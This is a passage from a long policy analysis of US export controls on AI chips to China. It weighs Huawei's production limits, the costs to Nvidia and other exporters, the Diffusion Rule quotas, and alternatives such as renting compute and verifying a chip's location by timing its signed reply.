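| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
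| Compute in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

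Chipmaking machines are the other limit. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the best factories in Taiwan fit about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as it does. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production line is already running at more than 93% of capacity. But SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could get millions of processors a month from less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. SMIC could presumably make room by turning away other customers, so for now memory is the tighter limit.

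If a shortage of memory limits Huawei's production, another order from Alibaba this year would lengthen the queue or raise the price without producing another chip. That is the best reason to think American sales would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips. Over several years the argument is weaker, because high prices attract investment. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, put 5,000 silicon wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028. Chinese companies would surely have bought less of this memory from CXMT if they could still buy it from South Korea. But it is the controls on memory that backfire here, and the US could keep them while lifting its controls on AI chips.

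Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire thought 400,000 more likely and used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme case, but the extreme figure turned out to be about right. This is a reason for caution about forecasts for 2028. Much of the unexpected output, though, depended on foreign-made components. According to McGuire, the Taiwanese company TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processors for Huawei's chips in 2023 and 2024.

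That also undermines one of ITIF's examples. ITIF traces Huawei's AI chips from one that TSMC made in 2019 to the 910C of 2025, and presents them as the work of a Chinese industry that grew because of US restrictions. But engineers who took a 910C apart found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, so Huawei's success with the chip came partly from evading those restrictions.

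The other half of the backfire argument, that American firms fall behind for lack of Chinese revenue, has little support so far. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in raw speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it doesn't send to China to other buyers. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to a critic of the controls, accepts that they reduce American companies' sales but argues that the important measure is those companies' position relative to their competitors. By that measure, Nvidia has lost ground in the Chinese market but extended its technological lead.

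### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its size from a model of the cooling equipment, what is known about Huawei's chips, and satellite images that show whether the fans on the cooling towers are turning. The first building opened by June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 the site had 81,000 and drew 170 megawatts.

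Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to a November 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Horinger has 18% of that power, so each of its megawatts supports only about 40% as much computing. China has plenty of electricity and can make up for some of this by building more capacity, if it has the chips.

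The Horinger site is good evidence that Huawei has not caught up, but weaker evidence about China as a whole. Its 81,000 H100-equivalents equal about five weeks of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so most of Huawei's chips must be elsewhere. The satellite images also cannot show how large the site would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy from Nvidia.

DeepSeek's experience is more useful for judging the software argument. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 came out in the first half of 2026. Huawei said its systems were "fully adapted" to running the model, according to the South China Morning Post, though leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. DeepSeek warned that V4's capacity would be tight until Huawei's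 new chip, the Ascend 950, arrived later in the year. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

Huawei's chips compete better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them, because they are closer in memory bandwidth than in raw speed. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. So Huang's fear that Chinese developers will get used to Huawei is coming true for running models. For training, Epoch AI says, these developers "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

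### Chinese firms with and without controls

The closest thing to an experiment comes from an earlier export control. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, but after objections it dropped 18 from the final 2007 rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

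The restricted firms' imports of these goods fell by about 90% from the US and by 55% from the whole world, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The restricted firms then spent 49% more on research than the comparison firms and applied for 41% more patents. Patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled among their Chinese suppliers.

This is the best evidence for the backfire argument, but the results are less dramatic than they sound. The suppliers' related patent applications rose from about 2 a year per hundred firms to about 9. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Some firms may have become suppliers only because they had since learned to make the goods, which would exaggerate the effect. When the researchers matched each restricted firm with a very similar unrestricted one, patents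 still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The restricted firms patented more, but their sales fell by 3.4% on average.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) reports that Chinese firms under US sanctions became less profitable and less innovative, which contradicts Liu and colleagues. The two teams agree about suppliers, though. Han and colleagues find that firms upstream of the sanctioned sectors became more productive and did more original research. If the pattern holds for AI chips, a ban on Nvidia's sales would help the companies that make China's chips, memory and machines, but hurt the AI developers who have to use them.

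*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares companies on the Entity List with unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing cut a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, but rarely put it out of business. The data don't show whether listed companies moved work into new firms, as Huawei did when it sold Honor, so the true losses may be smaller.

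ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) uses Huawei to argue the opposite, describing the company as more innovative now than before the US tried to cut off its suppliers. Huawei's rotating chairman has thanked the US for its sanctions (ITIF, *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs*, 2026). But Huawei is the listed company with the most talent and state support, so its recovery doesn't show what happens to the others. The chairman's thanks are also weak evidence that the sanctions help Huawei, because if they were protecting it from Nvidia, it would be unwise to draw attention to that.

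China can also turn to suppliers outside the US. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose after the US imposed controls on the chip industry. This weakens the limit on Chinese production that supporters of the controls rely on.

None of this research is about AI chips. A firm can file more patents within a year or two, but building a memory-chip factory takes longer and requires machines that China can't freely buy. The evidence suggests that refusing to sell likely increases Chinese effort, but it doesn't measure how much of that effort results in chips.

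### An illustrative year

If Chinese companies made 1 million H100-equivalents in a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei alone, China would add 1 million that year without US sales. If the US sold it 1 million H200s and Chinese factories still sold everything they made, China would add 2 million. Even if every five imported chips displaced one H100-equivalent of Chinese output, the total would be 1.8 million. McGuire considers sales of 3 million H200s in a year, which he thinks would provide more compute than China could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

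Suppose that Chinese chip output grows by 40% a year if the US sells, and faster if it refuses. The table shows how long the extra Chinese chips would take to add up to all the chips the US has withheld, if none of the withheld chips reach China and imports displace no Chinese chips.

| Growth of Chinese output under refusal | US would have sold 1 million a year | US would have sold 3 million a year |
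|---|---|---|
| 40% (no boost) | never | never |
| 45% | 8 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 9 years |
| 60% | 5 years | 7 years |

At 50% growth, for example, Chinese factories would have made 8.3 million extra H100-equivalents by six years after the first refusal, while the US would have withheld 7 million. If smuggling and renting replaced half of what the US withheld, the extra production would make up for the other half in five years.

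These assumptions are fairly favorable to the opponents, because the boost to growth continues every year and American sales never increase. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to barely grow by 2028 if it must rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which leaves little room for a boost before then. There might be more room by 2030, when Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory.

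Whether a delay of five to ten years is worthwhile depends on which harm the controls are meant to prevent. Someone who expects AI to start speeding up its own development soon, as Amodei thinks possible, will care far more about China's compute in 2027 than in 2033. But there is more reason to consider the chips China will have later if the worry is decades of Chinese surveillance, or losing any influence over China's chip supply.

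### Making the world depend on American chips

Sacks's argument doesn't depend on Chinese chip output overtaking anyone else's. If Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's chips, the US could cut them off in a crisis, but it loses that leverage if they rely on Huawei. The Chinese government can see this too. Dependence gives the US leverage only if it might cut off supply, and a buyer who expects that will look for another supplier.

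The argument that refusing to sell strengthens Chinese chipmakers is stronger for sales to other countries, which have less reason than China to fear a cut-off and no Huawei of their own. But Huawei can't yet fill its orders at home, so it has few chips to offer them. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips the US planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. He also points out that selling to China could hurt American companies elsewhere. With enough H200s, Chinese cloud companies could build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies for the first time.

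### What would tell the two accounts apart

If Huawei is short of customers, sales of American chips should reduce its orders. If ByteDance and Tencent ordered less from Huawei once their H200s arrived, and nobody else bought the Huawei chips they gave up, opponents of the controls are right that American sales hold Huawei back. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, the H200s only added to China's compute.

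Huawei's output in 2027 will be a test of the supply limits, because the stockpile of foreign memory should have run out by then. Epoch AI's forecast implies that Huawei will struggle to maintain its 2026 output without more smuggling or slower memory. If Huawei makes, say, 3 million chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory that year, the limits are much looser than supporters of the controls believe, and the faster growth rates in the table become realistic.

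Another sign would be a Chinese developer choosing to train its best model on Huawei chips despite having enough Nvidia ones. That would mean the software gap had closed and Nvidia had lost most of its hold on its customers. Beijing's import licences will make all of this harder to judge, because a company allowed to import only a few H200s has to keep ordering from Huawei whichever account is true.

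## What the controls cost sellers, customers and allied countries

Refusing to sell chips has a cost even when the refusal works. Published estimates of this cost, which is C in the rule for weighing refusal, range from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars a year. They differ so much mainly because nobody can observe what the refused chips would have earned in China, or whether other buyers took them instead.

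### Write-downs and lost sales

The firmest figures on sellers' losses come from April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and components it had promised to buy. It told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD wrote off about $800 million for the MI308, its own chip for China.

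Nvidia and AMD recovered part of these write-offs. Nvidia soon sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, and AMD reversed about $360 million of its charge after it got permission to sell some MI308s in China.

A lost sale is harder to value than unsold stock. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, a profit margin roughly equal to Nvidia's. If Nvidia has already made the chip and nobody else wants it, it loses the full $30,000 by refusing the sale. If Nvidia never makes the chip, it loses the $22,500 profit. But if chips are scarce and an American customer is waiting to pay the same price, Nvidia loses nothing.

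For most of the past two years, chips have been scarce. Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025), and Nvidia still mentioned supply constraints in its report for the quarter to July 2026. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. It expects $130 billion in the following quarter without selling any data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

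The controls still cost Nvidia some profit while chips are scarce. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and it would probably have committed to more if it could count on Chinese orders. Nvidia also warns that customers may delay purchases because they lack data centres, electricity or capital. If those shortages are what limit sales outside China, a chip that Alibaba can't buy may go unsold instead of going to another customer. Nvidia therefore loses little on each blocked sale during a chip shortage, but could lose nearly the full profit once the shortage ends.

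Nvidia still has Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. This figure includes products other than AI chips, and some of the goods may have gone to other countries.

### Suppliers of blacklisted companies

Most American exporters can't replace a customer as easily as Nvidia can. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens to American firms when BIS blacklists their Chinese customers. They took the Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two similar lists, then used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American firms that had supplied them. They compared these suppliers' later sales, profits and staffing with those of similar-sized firms in the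 same industry that exported to China but not to a blacklisted customer.

The study's share-price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. After a listing, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5% further than market movements would explain. That is an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion in total. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks tightened their lending to them, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

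The suppliers did not make up for their lost customers over the next three years, either at home or in friendly countries. They also went further than the law required and became 50 to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell to blacklisted ones.

The $130 billion figure is less certain than the other results. In a later paper on investors' reactions, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli report that the suppliers' share prices recovered. They accept two possible explanations. Funds may have sold in a hurry and pushed prices below what the shares were worth, in which case much of the $130 billion was never a lasting loss. Or investors may have begun to demand a higher return for holding riskier shares, which would be a real cost to the firms.

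The study is also of limited use for AI chips because its share-price data end in 2022 and its data on business relationships end in 2023. It therefore mostly covers bans on named customers and omits the shortage that let Nvidia sell elsewhere. It is more useful for estimating what a maker of chipmaking machines or ordinary electronics could lose.

The 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia had similar side effects. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that affected American firms also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. Complying with a control may take money and staff that a firm would otherwise use to find customers, and smaller exporters presumably have less of both to spare.

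### ITIF's estimate of lost research

Opponents of the controls often argue that lost sales will make future American chips worse. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, estimates that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales and cut research spending by $14 billion in the first year of a complete break with China.

American firms supplied about half of the $151 billion of chips that China bought in 2024, or $77 billion. They spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so these sales fund about $14 billion of it. Long assumes that employment falls in proportion to sales, and that foreign competitors divide the lost business according to their current market shares.

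But the $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars, and Long says a complete break is hypothetical. The report's milder scenarios are closer to existing policy. In one, American firms lose a quarter of their Chinese sales, or $19 billion, and a little over $3 billion in research spending. The lost sales would be roughly the same if Nvidia lost all its Chinese revenue, which was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

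Even $3 billion is probably too high at the moment, because companies don't set research budgets as a fixed share of sales. Nvidia spent 58% more on research in the quarter to April 2026 than a year earlier, although it shipped none of the H200's generation of data-centre chips to China then. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no impact on innovation from the recent controls, but notes that innovation is harder for outsiders to judge than revenue. Long's assumption might hold better for a company with thin profits and few other customers.

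ITIF receives funding from technology companies and foundations, and Long takes most of the market figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. These figures are probably sound, but a funder that sells chips would benefit from the report's conclusion that controls should be kept "to a minimum".

### Quotas for countries that were not the target

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first attempt to ration chips for most of the world. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers based on their location. It set quotas in total processing performance, which the table converts into H200s.

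| Buyer | What the rule allowed |
|---|---|
| Companies from 18 favoured allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No fixed limit, if they certified that they met the conditions |
| Small customers in most other countries | About 1,700 H200s a year each, without a licence |
| All other licensed buyers in one of those countries, combined | About 50,000 H200s from 2025 to 2027 |
| A data-centre company there that BIS had vetted | About 40,000 H200s at first, rising to 320,000 by 2027 |
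| China and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of denial, as before |

A government in the middle group could double its country's quota of 50,000 chips by promising to protect them. The rule also required any big American cloud company with BIS's general approval to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

BIS argued that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover, and that large clusters anywhere could train dangerous models. It set the limits for vetted companies about a year behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

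The allegations against Megaspeed give this some support. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, nearly three times a middle-group country's ordinary quota. If such a quota had been in force early enough, it would have limited Megaspeed's purchases even if no one had suspected the company.

The allies in the middle group were offended. Poland, Portugal and Greece belong to both NATO and the European Union but were not on the favoured list, so a data centre in Warsaw faced a quota that one in Berlin did not. The European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on some member states, and argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule "misguided".

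The Trump administration announced the rule's end two days before companies had to comply, so the quotas never stopped a shipment, though some companies had presumably spent four months planning around them. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

### Orders on hold in five countries

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS imposed the November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without first asking for comments. Nanos and colleagues report that deliveries have halted, operators are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. An operator in Malaysia that had borrowed $400 million for a data centre at 8% interest would pay about $2.7 million in interest for each month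 without servers, in addition to any lost rent. A large company can survive such a delay, but an operator whose lender withdraws may not be able to wait for BIS to decide on a licence.

Nobody has yet published a reliable total for the cloud business delayed or cancelled. If BIS grants licences quickly, many of these orders will only be delayed.

### What buyers who are not the target are owed

A Brazilian hospital that wants AI servers has to wait for a licence because someone else in Brazil might resell chips to China, even though the US government doesn't accuse the hospital of any wrongdoing. Governments sometimes restrict innocent people to prevent harm by others. Airports, for example, search every passenger because staff can't tell in advance who is dangerous. Most people accept the search because it is short, applies to everyone and lets them board the plane afterwards.

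By that standard, the licence requirement in the five countries is easier to defend than the Diffusion Rule's quotas. It applies only where BIS claims a particular risk, and a buyer can get a licence by showing what the chips are for. Under the quotas, other honest companies could use up Portugal's share before an honest company in Lisbon placed its order. Information about its own business would not get it more chips unless it went through BIS's vetting as a data-centre operator.

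The five-country rule's exemption for companies with American headquarters is a weakness. It lets an American cloud company in Johor get chips more easily than a Malaysian company there. One reason for the exemption is security, since the US can more easily investigate and prosecute an American parent company. But it also favors American firms over local competitors, so BIS should have to show that a well-supervised Malaysian company is a greater risk.

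How much honest buyers should have to bear depends on how many of them there are. If one in five chips sent to a country ends up in China, refusing all sales to that country deprives honest buyers of four chips for every diverted chip it stops, and if the share is one in fifty, it deprives them of 49. Case-by-case licensing reduces this loss only if BIS can tell honest buyers from those who divert chips and answers applications promptly.

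US law gives little weight to losses in other countries, because it requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy. Someone who thinks a Malaysian engineer's livelihood matters as much as an American's will want those losses counted in full. The US also has a selfish reason to count them. It needs other governments to inspect data centres and restrict their own exports of chipmaking machines, and they may be less willing to help if they think the US is treating their companies unfairly.

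### When the rule changes after the chip is made

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the October 2023 limits, but BIS restricted it too eighteen months later. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* describes what followed. The administration reversed the H20 ban in July 2025 but issued licences only in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia earned only about $60 million from sales under the licences. The administration had also begun requiring licences for exports of chip-design software in May, and it lifted that restriction in July.

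These reversals are expensive because a chip made for one market may have no other buyers. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion from a chip for China if the rule lasts, and lose $5 billion on unsold stock if it changes. The project is worthwhile only if the rule has more than a one in three chance of lasting. If the company could sell the stock elsewhere and lose $0.5 billion instead, a 5% chance would be enough. The same reasoning applies to a data centre in Malaysia, which is harder to move than a stock of chips.

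Supporters of strict controls may not mind if companies stop designing chips to fit just under the limit. They can also point out that smugglers and stockpilers could plan around a perfectly predictable rule, which is a good reason for BIS to tighten a rule with little warning when it discovers a gap. But that doesn't justify restricting the H20 in April and permitting it in July, when the chip was just as useful to the Chinese army. ITIF complains that it can't tell whether the aim was security, revenue or leverage in trade talks, and companies trying to plan production can't tell either.

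### Moore's free-market case and the reply

In *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside*, the economist Stephen Moore (2026) puts the whole cost much higher. He says that American chipmakers lose $50 billion of sales a year, or $35 billion of profit at a 70% margin, and that the US Treasury loses about $7.5 billion in tax. Moore calls this a "Doomer Tax" and argues that it leaves companies with less to invest in their next chips. He also warns that customers elsewhere will look for suppliers they consider more reliable, and says the controls help China's own chipmakers.

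Moore accepts that national security sometimes justifies export controls, but objects to the ones on AI chips. The article says people would laugh if an American airline asked the government to stop Boeing from selling planes to a foreign airline just to avoid competition. Moore thinks AI developers such as Anthropic are doing the same with chips. That is a fair objection to any control meant to protect Anthropic's business, but it doesn't address concerns about hacking or surveillance.

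The $50 billion is about a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, a plausible size for the Chinese market. But it is a poor measure of what the controls cost, because it is accurate only if Nvidia would not have sold the same chips to anyone else and Beijing would have let them all in. Some of Nvidia's loss is also a gain for American developers, who get chips sooner when Chinese companies can't bid for them.

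A more basic reply from supporters of the controls is that a security measure should be judged by its net effect. A navy, for example, costs billions and earns nothing. Suppose the sale has a 1% chance each year of leading to some grave harm, and refusal averts half of it. If refusal costs $5 billion a year, it is worthwhile when the harm exceeds $1 trillion. At Moore's $35 billion, the harm would have to exceed $7 trillion. A major war could cost that much, so refusal could still be worthwhile at Moore's figure, but the case for it is considerably harder to make.

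If refusing to sell chips doesn't reduce the danger, even a small cost makes the controls a net loss, and Nvidia's record profits are no reason to take business away from it. Supporters also have to count the cost to Chinese buyers. Those without licences pay smugglers one and a half to two times the normal price. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025. Assuming a normal price of $30,000 each, buyers would have paid between $7 billion and $14 billion extra. Some of them are ordinary businesses, though an American official may not care about their loss.

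| Cost | Size | Who bears it | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 write-off | $4.5 billion, once | Shareholders | Good; from company accounts, though Nvidia later sold some of the stock |
| AMD's MI308 write-off | About $800 million, once, partly reversed | Shareholders | Good; from company accounts |
| Profit on sales refused in China | Near zero in a shortage, up to $35 billion a year on Moore's figures | Shareholders and the US Treasury | Poor; depends on other buyers and on Beijing |
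| Fall in suppliers' share prices | $130 billion in total, 2010–2022 | Shareholders | Careful study, but prices later recovered and few of the cases concern AI chips |
| Lost chip research | None found by CSIS; about $3 billion a year in Long's 25% scenario | Chip companies and their future customers | Poor; assumes that research falls in step with sales |
| Black-market mark-up | $7–14 billion in 2025 | Chinese buyers | Very rough |
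| Diffusion Rule quotas | No shipments stopped; planning costs and ill will unmeasured | Middle-group countries and cloud companies | No estimate |
| Delays in the five countries | Unknown | Local data centres, their customers and lenders | Early press reports only |
| Projects abandoned because rules keep changing | Unknown | Chip and data-centre companies | No estimate |

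## Alternatives to refusal: conditions, tracking and payment

Much of the harm from refusing to sell is avoidable if a milder measure would reduce the danger about as well. When the US government restricts a fundamental right such as free speech, courts often require it to use the least restrictive means of achieving its purpose. They don't require this of ordinary commercial regulation, so a chip seller couldn't insist on it. But anyone who presumes that sales should be allowed should apply the same test, and ECRA's instruction to control exports "only to the extent necessary" supports this.

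WTO law sensibly divides the burden of proof for this test when a state defends a trade restriction on health grounds. The complaining state must name an alternative, and the defending state must then show that the alternative would not protect it well enough or is not reasonably available. BIS can't disprove every possible alternative, but it can fairly be asked about the few that people have worked out in detail.

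A milder measure will rarely prevent quite as much harm as a ban, so the two have to be compared at the margin. If e₁ and C₁ are the effectiveness and cost of the ban, and e₂ and C₂ those of the alternative, the ban is better only when:

(e₁ − e₂) × p × H > C₁ − C₂

Suppose again that the harm is 9, and that a ban costs 1 and averts half the harm. The ban is better than free sale if the sale has more than a 22% probability of leading to the harm. Suppose also that an alternative costs 0.3 and averts 40% of the harm. The ban averts only a further 10% of the harm, for an extra cost of 0.7, so it is better than the alternative only if that probability is above 78%.

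### Selling a weaker chip

Performance limits are the oldest alternative to refusal. The H20, for example, has a total processing performance of 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the thresholds in the October 2023 rule. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast, so a developer who needs 10,000 H200s to train a model would need about 67,000 H20s. The H20s would also use nearly four times the electricity and need much more cabling.

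Running a model depends more on memory speed than on processing power, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word or fragment of a word. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce about 57 words or fragments a second for a single user. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second and can produce about 69. The H20 therefore runs the model at 83% of the H200's speed, with 15% of its processing power.

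The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. With more than about 37 users, the H20's slow arithmetic limits its speed and the H200 pulls ahead. But the H20 is still far more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP.

A limit on chips' processing speed makes sense if the danger is a Chinese developer training a model as good as the best American ones, though developers increasingly train models on the models' own output, which the H20 chip is good at producing. The limit makes much less sense if the danger is mass surveillance, which mostly involves running models rather than training them.

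The H20 also had fast connections to other chips, because the 2023 rule had dropped an earlier limit on connection speed. When the US restricted the chip in April 2025, Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* a concern that buyers could link many H20s into a supercomputer. NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction (NVIDIA, 2025). By August, when the US allowed sales of the chip to China again, President Trump was calling it "obsolete".

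ITIF would replace performance limits with a waiting period. Chinese companies could order any new chip 6 or 12 months after its release, so Nvidia would have no reason to design special models for them. At the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the newest chips would be about 1.6 times as fast, on average, as those available to Chinese buyers after a year's wait. That is a small handicap. Under this policy, Chinese companies could have been buying Nvidia's B200 for months.

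In another respect, ITIF's proposal is stricter than current policy, because it would ban all chip sales to companies on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That would rule out several buyers BIS has approved, such as Tencent and Alibaba. The proposal as a whole fits the narrow military version of the security case quite well, but it gives up most of the general lead.

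### Renting instead of selling

A company that rents out a chip can later cut off the customer's access, which it can't do after selling one. If a chip lasts five years and relations break down after one, a Chinese company that bought it can still use it for the other four. Renting therefore gives the US more leverage in a crisis than David Sacks's plan to make China depend on American chips by selling them.

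The owner of a data centre can also see some of what its tenants do. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical ways to oversee AI chips. Software trained on such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to disguise their work, and a customer can split a job among several providers so that none sees all of it.

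Chinese companies already rent computing power on a large scale. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) reports that ByteDance runs models on Amazon's cloud and trains its own on Oracle's machines in the United States. Since November 2026, the US has required licences for larger rentals of this kind in data centres abroad, but not in those at home. This seems backwards if the aim is to keep chips away from Chinese developers, but it is easier to defend if the aim is to keep the power to cut them off, because American officials can most easily give orders to data centres in the United States.

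Renting out chips can't protect a general lead in AI. A model trained on rented chips in Texas is as good as one trained in Shenzhen, and once the customer has downloaded the weights, ending the contract doesn't recover them. A provider that can monitor a customer and stop the work at any time also has less excuse for repression carried out on its machines than a manufacturer that sold the chips years ago.

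### Timing a chip's reply

Tracking would let companies sell chips and still find out where they go. Advanced AI chips contain a secret digital key that they can use to sign messages and prove their identity. To check where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

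The bound is loose because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. An operator can get a tighter estimate by assuming ordinary internet speeds, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could then make a chip look closer than it is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An operator could therefore tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Tencent's data centre or an army laboratory in the same city.

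Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to write the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even the top figure is half a percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Researchers have already built a rough version for Nvidia's H100. But the method doesn't work on chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because chips must be switched on and connected to reply.

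The paper proposes ten checks that the US could introduce within about a year. The table lists six of them, with the paper's effectiveness ratings.

| Check | How it works | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with export records | High | Expensive, and owners can stage it |
| Remote video inspection | Cameras show the servers to an auditor | Medium | AI can fake the footage |
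| Random return request | The owner sends a named chip to a US embassy within 24–48 hours | High | Needs a register of who owns each chip |
| Timed reply | A server times the chip's signed answer | High | Works only when the chip is running |
| Customer checks | The exporter looks for hidden owners behind the buyer | Medium | Of little use after the sale |
| Audit of rented compute | An auditor checks how much capacity each tenant gets | Medium | Intrusive for cloud companies |

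Requiring owners to return a few randomly chosen chips can expose large-scale smuggling. If the 37% of Megaspeed's reported chips that Nvidia had not catalogued had gone to China, a request for just five random chips would have had a 90% chance of including a missing one. The burden on honest owners is small, since a study of about 1,000 chips found that operators already replace roughly 9 in every 2,000 each year because of faults.

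A timed reply would also have exposed the dummy servers allegedly used in the Super Micro case. A dummy with a copied serial number can fool an inspector, but it can't sign a message with the real chip's key.

### What tracking could replace

A tracking system can't undo a sale any more than Mill's register of poison sales could, but it gives a much earlier warning. If a buyer's first thousand chips stop sending tracking signals, the exporter can withhold the next fifty thousand.

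Tracking also does not prevent renting, because a chip in Malaysia stays there when a Chinese customer rents it. If China would otherwise have bought 20% of the world's chips, as assumed earlier, smuggling and renting together reduced e to about 0.5. Stopping all smuggling would have raised e to about 0.7.

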